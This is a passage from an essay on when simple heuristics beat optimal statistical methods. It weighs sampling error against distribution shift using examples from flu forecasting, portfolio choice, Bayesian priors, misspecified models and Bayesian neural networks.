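In all these comparisons, the test cases came from the same population as the training cases. For example, methods trained on some German cities were tested on other German cities, with data from the same date. If a heuristic does better only because its rivals have too little data, its advantage should shrink as the sample grows.

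In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the house-price data, which cover 22 houses and so 231 pairs. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after training on 20 pairs, but worse after training on 100. Its lead lasted longer in the city contest, but 83 cities are still a small sample.

*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) gives an example from criminal profiling, in which the task is to guess where a burglar lives from the locations of his 15 burglaries. One method picks the average location. Another calculates the probability that he lives in each place, assuming that burglars are less likely to strike farther from home. With all 15 locations, the second method was almost exactly right and the average was off by about 1.5 km. With fewer than nine, the average had the smaller error. The burglar's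 home and habits stayed the same throughout the test, so the reversal came entirely from the number of observations.

Tests that run forward in time come closer to measuring robustness. Shops often want to know which of their past customers are still active. Some managers use a hiatus rule, which counts a customer as lost after, say, nine months without a purchase. Wübben and Wangenheim (2008) compared such rules with a standard statistical model, which they fitted to 40 weeks of purchases. Both methods then had to predict the next 40 weeks. Brighton and Gigerenzer report these accuracies:

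| Industry | Statistical model | Hiatus rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | 75% | 83% |
| Airline | 74% | 77% |
| Music | 77% | 77% |

But customers may have behaved much the same in both periods, in which case there was no shift to be robust to. The managers also chose the cutoffs from many years of experience, so the rule contained information that the 40 weeks of data did not.

### Google Flu Trends

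Conditions did change in the case of flu. Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate the share of visits to American doctors that were for flu-like illness. Its designers had selected the searches that best matched past flu seasons. A search that merely becomes more common every winter would match those seasons too, but it is a spurious feature and fails when an outbreak comes at another time of year. The system underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which began in spring. After a revision, it greatly overestimated flu in the winter of 2012–13.

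Katsikopoulos, Şimşek, Buckmann and Gigerenzer compared Google Flu Trends with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share of doctor visits related to flu will equal the most recent share on record. The heuristic uses only that one number, but its forecasts were more accurate.

The heuristic's error depends only on how fast flu spreads, so a change in how people search cannot affect it. Suppose the share of flu visits rises from 2% to 5% over 16 weeks, and the latest official figure is two weeks old (the numbers are invented). The heuristic is then about 0.4 points too low. More search data from the old distribution would not have helped a search-based model close the gap with the heuristic, because the relation between searches and illness had changed.

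This fits the accuracy-robustness explanation better than the city contests do. But the two methods also used different information. The heuristic used the latest official count, while Google's system used searches to estimate the official count before it was published. Some of the heuristic's advantage must come from having a recent, direct measurement. A comparison that isolated the effect of simplicity would give a complex model the same measurement and let it learn how much weight to give the searches each week.

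### Equal shares in a portfolio

Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize partly for a method of dividing money optimally between investments, given their average returns, variances and correlations. He divided his own retirement savings equally. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested equal division, known as 1/N, against 14 optimising methods on seven sets of investments. They estimated each optimising method's inputs from ten years of data, used the method to choose a portfolio for the next month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

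In Brighton and Gigerenzer's summary, 1/N ranked first of the 15 on certainty-equivalent return (the safe return an investor would accept instead), second on how little trading it needed, and fifth on return per unit of risk. None of the optimising methods consistently earned better returns.

Markets change, so shift is an obvious suspect. We can check whether estimation error would be enough without it. Suppose investors value a portfolio at its average return above a safe asset, minus γ/2 times its variance, where γ measures their dislike of risk. If they choose the right total amount to invest, a portfolio is worth S²/2γ, where S is its Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by the standard deviation. Now suppose they know the variances and correlations but have to estimate the average returns of N funds from T months of data. The errors lower the expected value of the optimised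 portfolio by N/(2γT). Optimising is therefore better than equal shares only if

S² (optimal) − S² (equal shares) > N/T

Suppose the monthly Sharpe ratios are 0.15 for the truly optimal portfolio and 0.12 for equal shares (again invented). The left side is then 0.0081. With 25 funds and ten years of data, the right side is 0.208, about 26 times as large. Investors would need roughly 3,100 months of data, or more than 250 years, before optimising did better than equal shares.

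DeMiguel and colleagues reached similar figures of about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, using calculations based on the American stock market. Such calculations keep the distribution of returns fixed, so estimation error alone can account for the success of 1/N.

Shift may still have contributed to the results on real data, because the test ran forward through time. Shuffling the months before running the same test would remove most of the shift but leave the estimation error, so the difference between the two results would roughly measure what shift adds. Shift and estimation error also make each other worse, because estimating returns accurately takes centuries of data, and the market of 250 years ago is unlikely to resemble today's.

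Restrictions milder than 1/N can help too. Jagannathan and Ma (2003) found that portfolios often did better under constraints that investors knew to be wrong. So investors have options between trusting all the estimates and ignoring them.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues prove that equal weighting and take-the-best are limits of Bayesian regression as the prior becomes infinitely strong. They argue that a prior of moderate strength does better, so they object to less-is-more claims.

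For equal weights, they assume that the learner knows the direction of each cue, for example that a football team points to a larger city. Each weight w has a prior that is half of a bell curve, starting at zero, whose width is set by η. Let u = w/η, so that the prior for u is the same whatever the value of η. After seeing the data, the probability of u is proportional to

prior(u) × exp(−|y − ηXu|²/2σ²)

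As η approaches zero, the prior on the weights becomes stronger and u disappears from the second factor. The data then have no effect, and every u has the same average, √(2/π), or about 0.80. Since only the relative sizes of the weights matter in choosing between two cities, using these averages is equal weighting. A very large η gives something close to ordinary regression.

A second model leads to take-the-best. Its prior suppresses only what the data show about how the cues vary together. In the limit, each cue gets the weight it would have if it were the only one. If a cue gives R right answers and W wrong ones, with each cue and answer coded as +1 or −1, its weight by itself is (R − W)/(R + W). This equals 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. The cue with the largest weight among those that distinguish the two cities then decides the answer, as in take-the-best.

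Parpart and colleagues tested a range of priors on the 20 datasets from the original contests, with 10, 20 or 115 training pairs and 1,000 random splits. A prior of intermediate strength did best in every dataset and at every sample size. When both methods were given the directions of the cues, even the regression-like extreme did better than equal weights. This suggests that regression lost to equal weighting in earlier contests partly because it got the directions of some cues wrong.

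The example with five cues shows why the best prior is so reliably in the middle. Let a learner move its estimated weights a fraction s of the way from their common average to the regression estimates. Its excess risk is

1/n + 0.10(1 − s)² + 4s²/n

Moving slightly away from s = 0 always lowers this, and so does moving slightly down from s = 1.

| Training examples | Equal weights (s = 0) | Regression (s = 1) | Best mixture |
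| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.117 (s = 0.33) |
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.075 (s = 0.5) |
| 200 | 0.105 | 0.025 | 0.022 (s = 0.83) |

Equal weights could be best only if the true weights were exactly equal, and plain regression only if there were no noise. This is a strong argument against Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that "minds would not gain anything from relying on complex strategies" where a less-is-more effect occurs, because minds would gain from a complex strategy with a suitable prior.

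Someone still has to choose the strength of the prior. Parpart and colleagues' curves show which strength did best on the test pairs, but a learner with ten examples doesn't have that information. A heuristic doesn't require this choice, and in the table it does better than regression at 20 examples. So the heuristic can still be a reasonable choice for a learner who can't find the better compromise.

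The objection also leaves robustness untouched, because Parpart and colleagues drew their training and test pairs at random from the same data. We can see what a shift would do by giving the five-cue learners unlimited data and then changing the true weights:

| Weights used | No change | Order of importance reverses | Strongest cue changes direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
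| Halfway to equal | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.825 |
| Equal | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| No cues at all | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Equal weights give complete protection against a change in which cues matter most, and sampling error plays no part in this. They give little protection if a cue starts to point the other way, and using no cues would then be better. To find out which kind of change is typical, researchers would have to train both methods on plenty of data from one period or place and test them on another, which the well-known contests did not do.

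### The defenders' reply

In reply to Parpart and colleagues, Brighton accepts that one can rewrite a heuristic as a probabilistic model, but denies that this explains its success. A prior is the right one only if it matches the process that produces the data. Brighton argues that nobody knows that process for bank failures, burglaries and financial markets, and that it may not be stable enough to have a fixed probability distribution. If so, there is no optimal answer for a heuristic to approximate, and we can only compare how well different methods predict.

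Brighton draws on a distinction by the statistician Leo Breiman. Some statisticians propose a model of how the data arise and derive the best predictions from it. Others treat the process as a black box and look for algorithms that predict well. Brighton places the study of heuristics in the second group. He thinks the first group tends to suffer from what he and Gigerenzer call the "bias bias", a habit of looking for models that represent the world faithfully while paying little attention to how much their predictions vary from sample to sample.

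One of his examples is bank regulation. Haldane and Madouros (2012) studied about 8,500 American banks, 442 of which failed. All five standard indicators of a bank's health helped explain past failures. But when they estimated the models from small samples and used them to predict whether other banks would fail, a single measure of liquidity did better than all five indicators together.

This is a sound warning about method, but it doesn't justify the strong form of the less-is-more claim. Someone who only compares methods can include regression with a moderate prior, which would have performed best on the 20 datasets with the right setting. The two sides also agree more than they seem to. Brighton and Gigerenzer described equal weights as an extreme case of shrinkage three years before Parpart and colleagues published their proofs, and Brighton and Gigerenzer also note that combining several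 complex models can reduce variance too.

Brighton's list of sources of uncertainty includes two ways the world may change, covariate shift and "predictive shift", his term for a change in the relation between inputs and answer. But he attributes the success of heuristics to their low variance, and he doesn't measure how much of their advantage comes from either kind of shift.

### Learning when the world may change

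In a typical psychology experiment on learning over time, people see a series of outcomes and predict the next one, while the process that produces the outcomes sometimes changes without warning.

Suppose outcomes vary around an unknown level with variance 1. If the level never changes, the best estimate is the average of all outcomes so far. A simpler learner keeps a running estimate and moves it a tenth of the way toward each new outcome, so old outcomes gradually lose influence. The table gives the expected squared error of both estimates after a long stable period, and again ten outcomes after the level jumps by 2.

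| Learner | Stable, 100 outcomes | Ten outcomes after the jump | Stable, 1,000 outcomes | Ten outcomes after the jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of everything | 0.01 | 3.3 | 0.001 | 3.9 |
| Running estimate | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.54 |

The running estimate is less accurate while the world is stable and much more accurate after a change. The longer the stable period, the larger its advantage after the change. When a simple rule does better because of sampling error, a longer stable period shrinks its advantage.

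People do tend to learn in this way. Ryali, Reddy and Yu (2018) start from earlier findings that people expect sudden changes even where the statistics are stable. The exact Bayesian method for a world with such changes takes a lot of computation because it has to consider every possible time of the last change. The researchers studied a much simpler rule, a running estimate that keeps drifting back toward a fixed initial guess. The rule doesn't track the uncertainty of its estimate, yet its predictions came close to the Bayesian ones. It also matched people's behaviour in a visual search task about as well as the full Bayesian model. The researchers explain that when each outcome carries little information, changes are hard to detect, and accurate prediction doesn't require detecting them.

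This shows that a crude rule can be nearly optimal for a changing world with little computation. Whether it also shows that a suboptimal learner is more robust depends on which task we judge the rule on, because it is suboptimal for the stable task people were given but close to optimal for the changing one they seemed to expect.

Findling and Wyart studied a more surprising imperfection, random noise in the learner's own computations. They trained artificial neural networks, some with this noise and some without, on decision problems, then tested them under kinds of uncertainty absent from training. Unlike the noise-free networks, those with moderate noise adapted to the new conditions in ways characteristic of optimal inference, as people did on similar problems.

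Regularisation is part of the explanation. Findling and Wyart found that internal noise regularised the networks' weights during training, much as random noise in the inputs acts like a ridge penalty on a linear model. The noise also changed how the networks' activity developed after training. The uncertain conditions were new to the networks, so the study does test them under distribution shift. It is only indirect evidence about people, because the experimenters could switch off the noise in a network but not in a brain.

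### When people's simple rules are not stable

The defence of heuristics assumes that simple strategies have low variance. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022) found that this assumption can be wrong for the strategies people actually use. Their participants had to draw conclusions from rare events, for example by judging which of two jars a handful of balls came from when one colour was rare in both. People who used simple rules tended to have little bias but high variance. Those who used more complex, roughly Bayesian strategies tended to have lower variance but more bias, which arose because they had tuned their strategies wrongly.

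An invented example shows how the usual pattern can reverse. Red balls make up 10% of one jar and 20% of another, and a person sees five balls from one of the jars, each equally likely, and guesses which jar they came from. A simple rule is to choose the redder jar if any ball is red. This rule is optimal here, and it is right 63% of the time. A second person calculates the probabilities correctly but believes that the redder jar is half red. To this person, a single red ball seems more likely to have come from the other jar, so they choose the redder jar only if they see at least two. They choose it 17% of the time, compared with 54% under the simple rule, so their answers vary less from sample to sample but are heavily biased toward the other jar. They are right 59% of the time.

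A complex strategy with wrong settings can behave like a rigid one. Overall, the participants with more complex strategies tended to have lower bias and lower variance. This counts against the idea that human judgement generally benefits from simplicity.

Fast learning can likewise come from mistaking noise for change, which makes people learn faster when they should learn more slowly. How far an estimate should move toward each new outcome depends on why the outcomes vary. If the noise in each outcome has variance 1 and the true level drifts by an amount with variance 0.01 at each step, the best fraction of the distance to move is about 0.095. If the noise variance becomes four times as large, the best fraction falls to about 0.05, because each outcome is a less reliable guide to the true level. If the drift variance becomes four times as large instead, the best fraction rises to 0.18.

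Pulcu and Browning (2025, *eLife*) found evidence that people mistake noise for change. Their participants adjusted properly when the process became more changeable, but not when it became noisier. Based on a model of their choices, participants seemed to be trying to take noise into account, but estimated it imprecisely and attributed some of it to change. If so, their fast learning came from misreading the situation. It might still protect them if the process did change, but only as a side effect.

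### How to tell robustness from other explanations

People who give too much weight to recent outcomes may be preparing for change, forgetting older outcomes, or mistaking noise for change. Data from a stable experiment fit all three explanations, so showing afterwards that the bias would have been useful in a changing world is weak evidence that people were preparing for change.

Other experiments could distinguish between these explanations. If memory is the problem, a written record of all past outcomes should reduce the bias. If people are mistaking noise for change, showing them how noisy the outcomes are should reduce it. If the bias prepares people for change, it should persist despite both measures and be stronger in people who have recently experienced more change. With plenty of data, the biased learners should also be less accurate than an unbiased learner in stable conditions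 but more accurate after changes of a kind the researchers specified beforehand.

Researchers need to specify the changes beforehand because they could otherwise use "robustness" to excuse almost any error. Overreacting to news is robust if the world changes often, but so is underreacting if the news is mostly noise. Gigerenzer and Brighton make the same complaint about an older explanation, "representativeness". It doesn't rule out either of two opposite expectations, because psychologists have used it to explain both why people expect black after a run of red at roulette and why they expect a basketball player to keep scoring after a run of successes.

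Researchers also have to show that people use the rule. Gigerenzer and Brighton recommend testing several strategies against each other, separately for each person. The results can depend heavily on what counts as using the rule. In two experiments by Newell, Weston and Shanks (2003), people followed the individual steps of take-the-best in 75% to 92% of cases, but only a third of them followed all the steps consistently enough to meet the researchers' standard.

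Parpart and colleagues also raise the possibility that people use something like regression with a moderate prior, which would often give the same answers as a heuristic. Heuristics would then fit people's choices well without being how people think. Alternatively, the moderate strategy may be too difficult for the brain, and people may use heuristics because they approximate it with less effort. That would bring back the old explanation that heuristics save effort but lose some accuracy.

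## Is the suboptimal learner simply optimal for another problem?

We can usually redescribe a learner that does better after a shift as optimal for some wider problem, much as Parpart and colleagues redescribed take-the-best as a limit of Bayesian regression. One could object, then, that the learner was better suited to the whole range of situations it might face, and that we called it suboptimal only because we judged it on one of them.

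This is largely correct about the hospital example but less useful as advice, because nobody can find the optimal learner for the wider problem without specifying that problem.

### A hospital that may reverse its prescribing

In that example, a predictor of the form C + b(S − C) estimates how ill a patient is from a known cause, C, and a drug dose, S. The best weight on the dose in training is b = 0.5. Suppose we have to fix b in advance, and that with probability p the next hospital will give its sickest patients less of the drug (a = −1) instead of more (a = 1). The expected risk is

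(1 − p)[(1 − b)² + b²] + p[(1 + b)² + 5b²] = 1 − 2(1 − 2p)b + (2 + 4p)b²

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

b = (1 − 2p)/(2 + 4p)

| Chance of a reversal | b = 0.5 | b = 0.25 | b = 0 | Best b, and its risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.5, 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33, 0.73 |
| 1 in 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.25, 0.83 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1 | 0, 1.00 |

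When the chance is 1 in 6, the training-optimal predictor and the one that ignores the dose are equally good, and the compromise beats both. So the compromise is optimal for the mixture even though it is suboptimal in training.

It is optimal only among predictors of this form, though. At a reversed hospital, patients with more exposure to the cause tend to get smaller doses, so a learner can detect the reversal from the records before anyone knows how ill the patients were. Each patient's record multiplies the odds of a reversal by exp(−CS), and CS averages 1 at an ordinary hospital and −1 at a reversed one. After a few dozen patients, the learner could be nearly certain which kind of hospital it was in and switch to the right formula, with a risk of 0.5 at either kind. If the records are available, this works much better than a cautious fixed weight.

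### What the redescription leaves out

For every b between 0 and 0.5, some value of p makes that b the best choice. If b = 0.4 does well at a new hospital, we can always say afterwards that it was optimal for a 5.6% chance of reversal. This doesn't excuse every learner. If a can take any values with any probabilities, the best weight is

b = E[a] / 2E[a² − a + 1]

which never exceeds ½, because E[a² − a + 1] is larger than E[a] by E[(a − 1)²]. A predictor with b = 0.6 is therefore not optimal for any mixture of prescribing habits.

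To choose among the remaining weights, we need both p and a list of the possible shifts, and the first hospital's records contain neither. Different lists can give quite different weights. If the possible shift makes doses unrelated to severity (a = 0) instead of reversing the relationship, the best weight is (1 − p)/2, so p = 1/6 gives b = 0.42 instead of 0.25.

The redescription is also compatible with the accuracy-robustness explanation, which accounts for why the best b falls as p rises.

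### When every hypothesis is wrong

A Bayesian could reply that p is another unknown and should have its own prior. This works if the prior covers the truth, but a Bayes-optimal learner loses its guarantee under misspecification, when its hypotheses do not include the truth.

More data generally doesn't help when the model is misspecified. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of misspecification does not. Under certain conditions, the posterior settles on the hypothesis with the lowest expected log-loss (minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened), but that hypothesis can still be far from the truth.

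Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use a coin to show how a learner can become almost certain of one of two equally wrong hypotheses. Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time, and thinks them equally likely. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% hypothesis by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of over a million to one. A fair coin produces a split at least this uneven more than a third of the time.

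Their main example is a regression problem. Half of the data points lie exactly at x = 0, y = 0. For the others, x is anywhere between −1 and 1, and y is random noise around zero. The learner considers polynomials of order 0 to 50 and assumes the noise is equally large everywhere. The right curve, a flat line, is among its hypotheses and has substantial prior weight. Only the assumption about noise is wrong, yet the posterior favours increasingly complicated curves as the data grow.

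In a version with 50 possible inputs, four of which mattered, the Bayesian predictions had about three times the squared error of the best available predictor until there were about 100 examples. The Bayesian learner eventually recovered, but adding 50 more irrelevant inputs delayed the recovery. When the assumption about noise was correct, the extra inputs did no harm. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that the learner would never recover with unlimited inputs, though they don't prove this.

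The problem arises because averaging complicated curves that nearly agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere gives a mixture whose predictions are narrow at zero and spread out elsewhere. This matches the real noise better than any single hypothesis can, so the mixture has a good log-loss, and Bayesian updating still has a guarantee about log-loss when every hypothesis is wrong. But the mixture's average curve predicts y poorly, so its squared error is high.

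Their repair gives the data less weight:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. With η = 0.4, roughly the value chosen in the polynomial example, 100 data points count as 40. To choose η, the SafeBayes method goes through the data in order for each candidate value, forming a posterior from the earlier points and calculating the expected log-loss on the next point of a single hypothesis drawn from that posterior. It then uses the η with the lowest total loss. Scoring hypotheses individually penalises a posterior whose hypotheses predict well only as a mixture. SafeBayes did far better than ordinary updating when the noise assumption was wrong, and in most cases only slightly worse when it was right.

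We can also partly describe this repair as optimal learning with a different prior. In linear regression, updating with η = 0.4 gives the same average coefficients as ordinary updating with a stronger prior, one that makes the ridge penalty 2.5 times as large. But when Grünwald and van Ommen used a standard Bayesian method to set the prior's strength from the data, the resulting prior was far too weak, even though a suitable one existed.

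The training and test data in these experiments come from the same distribution, so the results are not evidence about distribution shift. Grünwald and van Ommen also call their example "evilly chosen", and other common model selection methods, including cross-validation, had severe problems with it too.

Giving the data less weight does not always help. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves that once the posterior has concentrated around one hypothesis, changing η makes almost no difference to predictions, even under misspecification. The regression example is consistent with this result, because its posterior stays spread out for a long time. According to *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023), Bayesian neural networks typically predict better with a sharpened posterior, whereas SafeBayes flattens it.

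### Averaging over neural networks

Bayesian averaging can also fail when the hypotheses include a good one. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over all its weights and predicts by averaging over the networks this distribution allows. People often expect this averaging to work well on unfamiliar data, because the networks' predictions should differ there, making the average less confident.

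Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, compared a close approximation to the full Bayesian average with the single most probable network, which is roughly what ordinary training finds. On unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, the average was over 5 percentage points more accurate. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 44% accurate, while the single network was 69% accurate.

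Handwritten digits show the mechanism most clearly:

1. The corner pixels are black in every training image, so their value is always zero.
2. The network multiplies each pixel by a weight. The corner weights have no effect on any training prediction, so the data contain no information about them.
3. Their posterior is therefore identical to their prior, and each network in the average has random corner weights.
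4. The single most probable network sets these weights to zero, where the prior is highest.
5. If noise lights up the corners of a test image, the single network ignores it, while the networks in the average multiply it by random numbers.

In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel in the average, but in a neural network they generally don't. Suppose a unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if this is positive, and zero otherwise. To take invented numbers, its usual weighted inputs add up to 1, and a corner pixel takes the value 3, with a weight drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 with variance 1. Averaged over that random weight, the unit's output is 1.76 instead of 1. If the usual weighted inputs add up to −1, the average is 0.76 instead of 0.

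The same thing happens along any direction in which the training inputs never vary, even if no single pixel is constant. Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digits along the 50 directions with the least variation in training. The noise badly hurt the Bayesian average but barely affected the single network. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

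Their remedy is a new prior that gives weights little spread in directions where the training inputs vary little. It improved accuracy on most of the altered images, but the Bayesian average still did worse than the single network on CIFAR-10 photographs with changed contrast.

The redescription works well here because the single network behaves as if it had a better prior. The original prior treated a corner pixel as no less likely to matter than one in the middle, which is implausible for handwritten digits. But researchers found the better prior by working out why the original one failed. Until then the original had looked harmless, because it gave good results on unshifted data.

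This case also only partly fits the accuracy-robustness explanation. The single network was less accurate before the shift and more accurate after it, but random corner weights add nothing to accuracy in training, so the average's lead before the shift didn't come from them. An average of ten separately trained networks, each close to a most probable one, did better than the full Bayesian average on most of the altered images, so averaging isn't always harmful. The experiments used small networks because accurate Bayesian averaging takes so much computation.

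### Can the wrong training data help?

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) allows the best efficient learner for each training distribution, so a bad learner cannot explain any advantage of training on data that differ from the test data. A learner is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

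Mismatched data can still help if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe they exist.

The proof uses a secret key that can be read from the answers to a few inputs. Suppose the key has 100 bits and determines the yes-or-no answer to every 100-bit string. The answers to 100 special strings are the bits of the key, while the answers to all other strings look random to any efficient learner without the key. The test draws strings uniformly from all 2¹⁰⁰.

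A learner trained on data from the test distribution will practically never see a special string, because the chance is about 8 in 10²⁹ per example, so it can do little better than guess. If the training data contain only special strings, the learner will have seen all of them after about 500 examples on average. It then knows the key and can compute every answer.

With unlimited computing time the advantage would disappear, because a learner could try all 2¹⁰⁰ keys against a modest number of ordinary examples. The result is therefore consistent with the idea that an ideal learner does best with matching data, but it shows that a learner with limited time may not. Pérez-Guijarro accepts that the construction relies on some examples being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. Because the result concerns which data to train on, it gives no reason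 to expect a worse learner to do better with the data it has.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems appear to prove that no learner is better than another if the possible shifts are unknown. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a learner that predicts each morning, for three days, whether its oatmeal will be tasty, based on the previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible learners. Every learner makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Averaged over the histories, every learner is therefore wrong half the time.

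A similar result holds for classification if we count only mistakes on inputs outside the training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) defends this way of counting on the grounds that we are usually not interested in how well a learner reproduces its training data.

The equal averages depend on giving every history the same weight. Under that assumption, two tasty breakfasts make a third no more likely, so the past contains no information about the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this assumes learning is impossible, and they see no reason to accept the assumption. They conclude from the theorems that no learner using only data is best in every possible situation, so every such learner needs some inductive bias.

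They also argue that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses chosen by the user, so we can judge a method by how well it does relative to that set. Choosing the hypothesis with the fewest training errors comes with guarantees of this kind, unlike choosing the one with the most errors.

The theorems therefore don't imply that a suboptimal learner can be expected to perform as well as an optimal one after a shift. In the hospital example, suppose the dose is equally likely to rise or fall with severity. If the effect of C is stable, the best weight on the dose is zero, and a predictor that uses C alone has half the risk of one that always predicts the average. Some learners are better than others even if we assume only that a single relation is stable.

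### Should the Bayesian ideal guide reasoning anyway?

The forum post *Against strong bayesianism* argues that ideal Bayesian reasoning is little help in understanding real reasoners. It is responding to the view that Bayesian updating is the ideal form of reasoning, and that other methods work only to the extent that they approximate it. To be sure of including the truth, an ideal Bayesian would have to consider every way the universe could be, for example by listing every possible computer program, and work out what each one predicts. The post compares this to a giant lookup table containing the best response to everything that could happen in the next million years. Studying such a table would teach us little about thinking, even though its responses would be perfect.

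The post also argues that imitating the ideal can lead to bad advice. An ideal Bayesian never needs to reconsider old evidence, because it has already drawn every conclusion from it. It also gains nothing from making predictions in advance, whereas people do, because predicting first stops them from inventing explanations afterwards. According to the post, advice such as starting from base rates is sound but doesn't need a proof of optimality to justify it.

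One reply to the post compares the ideal to the Carnot engine, which sets the theoretical limit on the efficiency of heat engines. Engineers can use it as a target, even though writing its equations on a car won't improve the car. Another commenter reports finding a fault in a company's spelling checker by asking which parts of the code represented the prior and which the evidence. Two exponents differed for no good reason, and the difference had seemed to help only because some of the test data were also in the training data.

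These replies show that the Bayesian framework can help find mistakes. The comparison with Carnot is weaker, because the Bayesian optimum depends on a prior over all the possibilities, which nobody can write down for an open-ended problem, while Carnot's limit depends only on two temperatures that an engineer can measure.

A partial list of shifts can still be useful. In the hospital example, b = 0.25 does better than both b = 0.5 and b = 0 when the chance of a reversal, p, is between about 7% and 30%, so a rough guess at p is enough to justify choosing it. But the calculation covers only the shifts on the list. If a new treatment makes exposure to the toxin harmless instead, b = 0.25 has a risk of 1.19 and does worse than the training-optimal b = 0.5.
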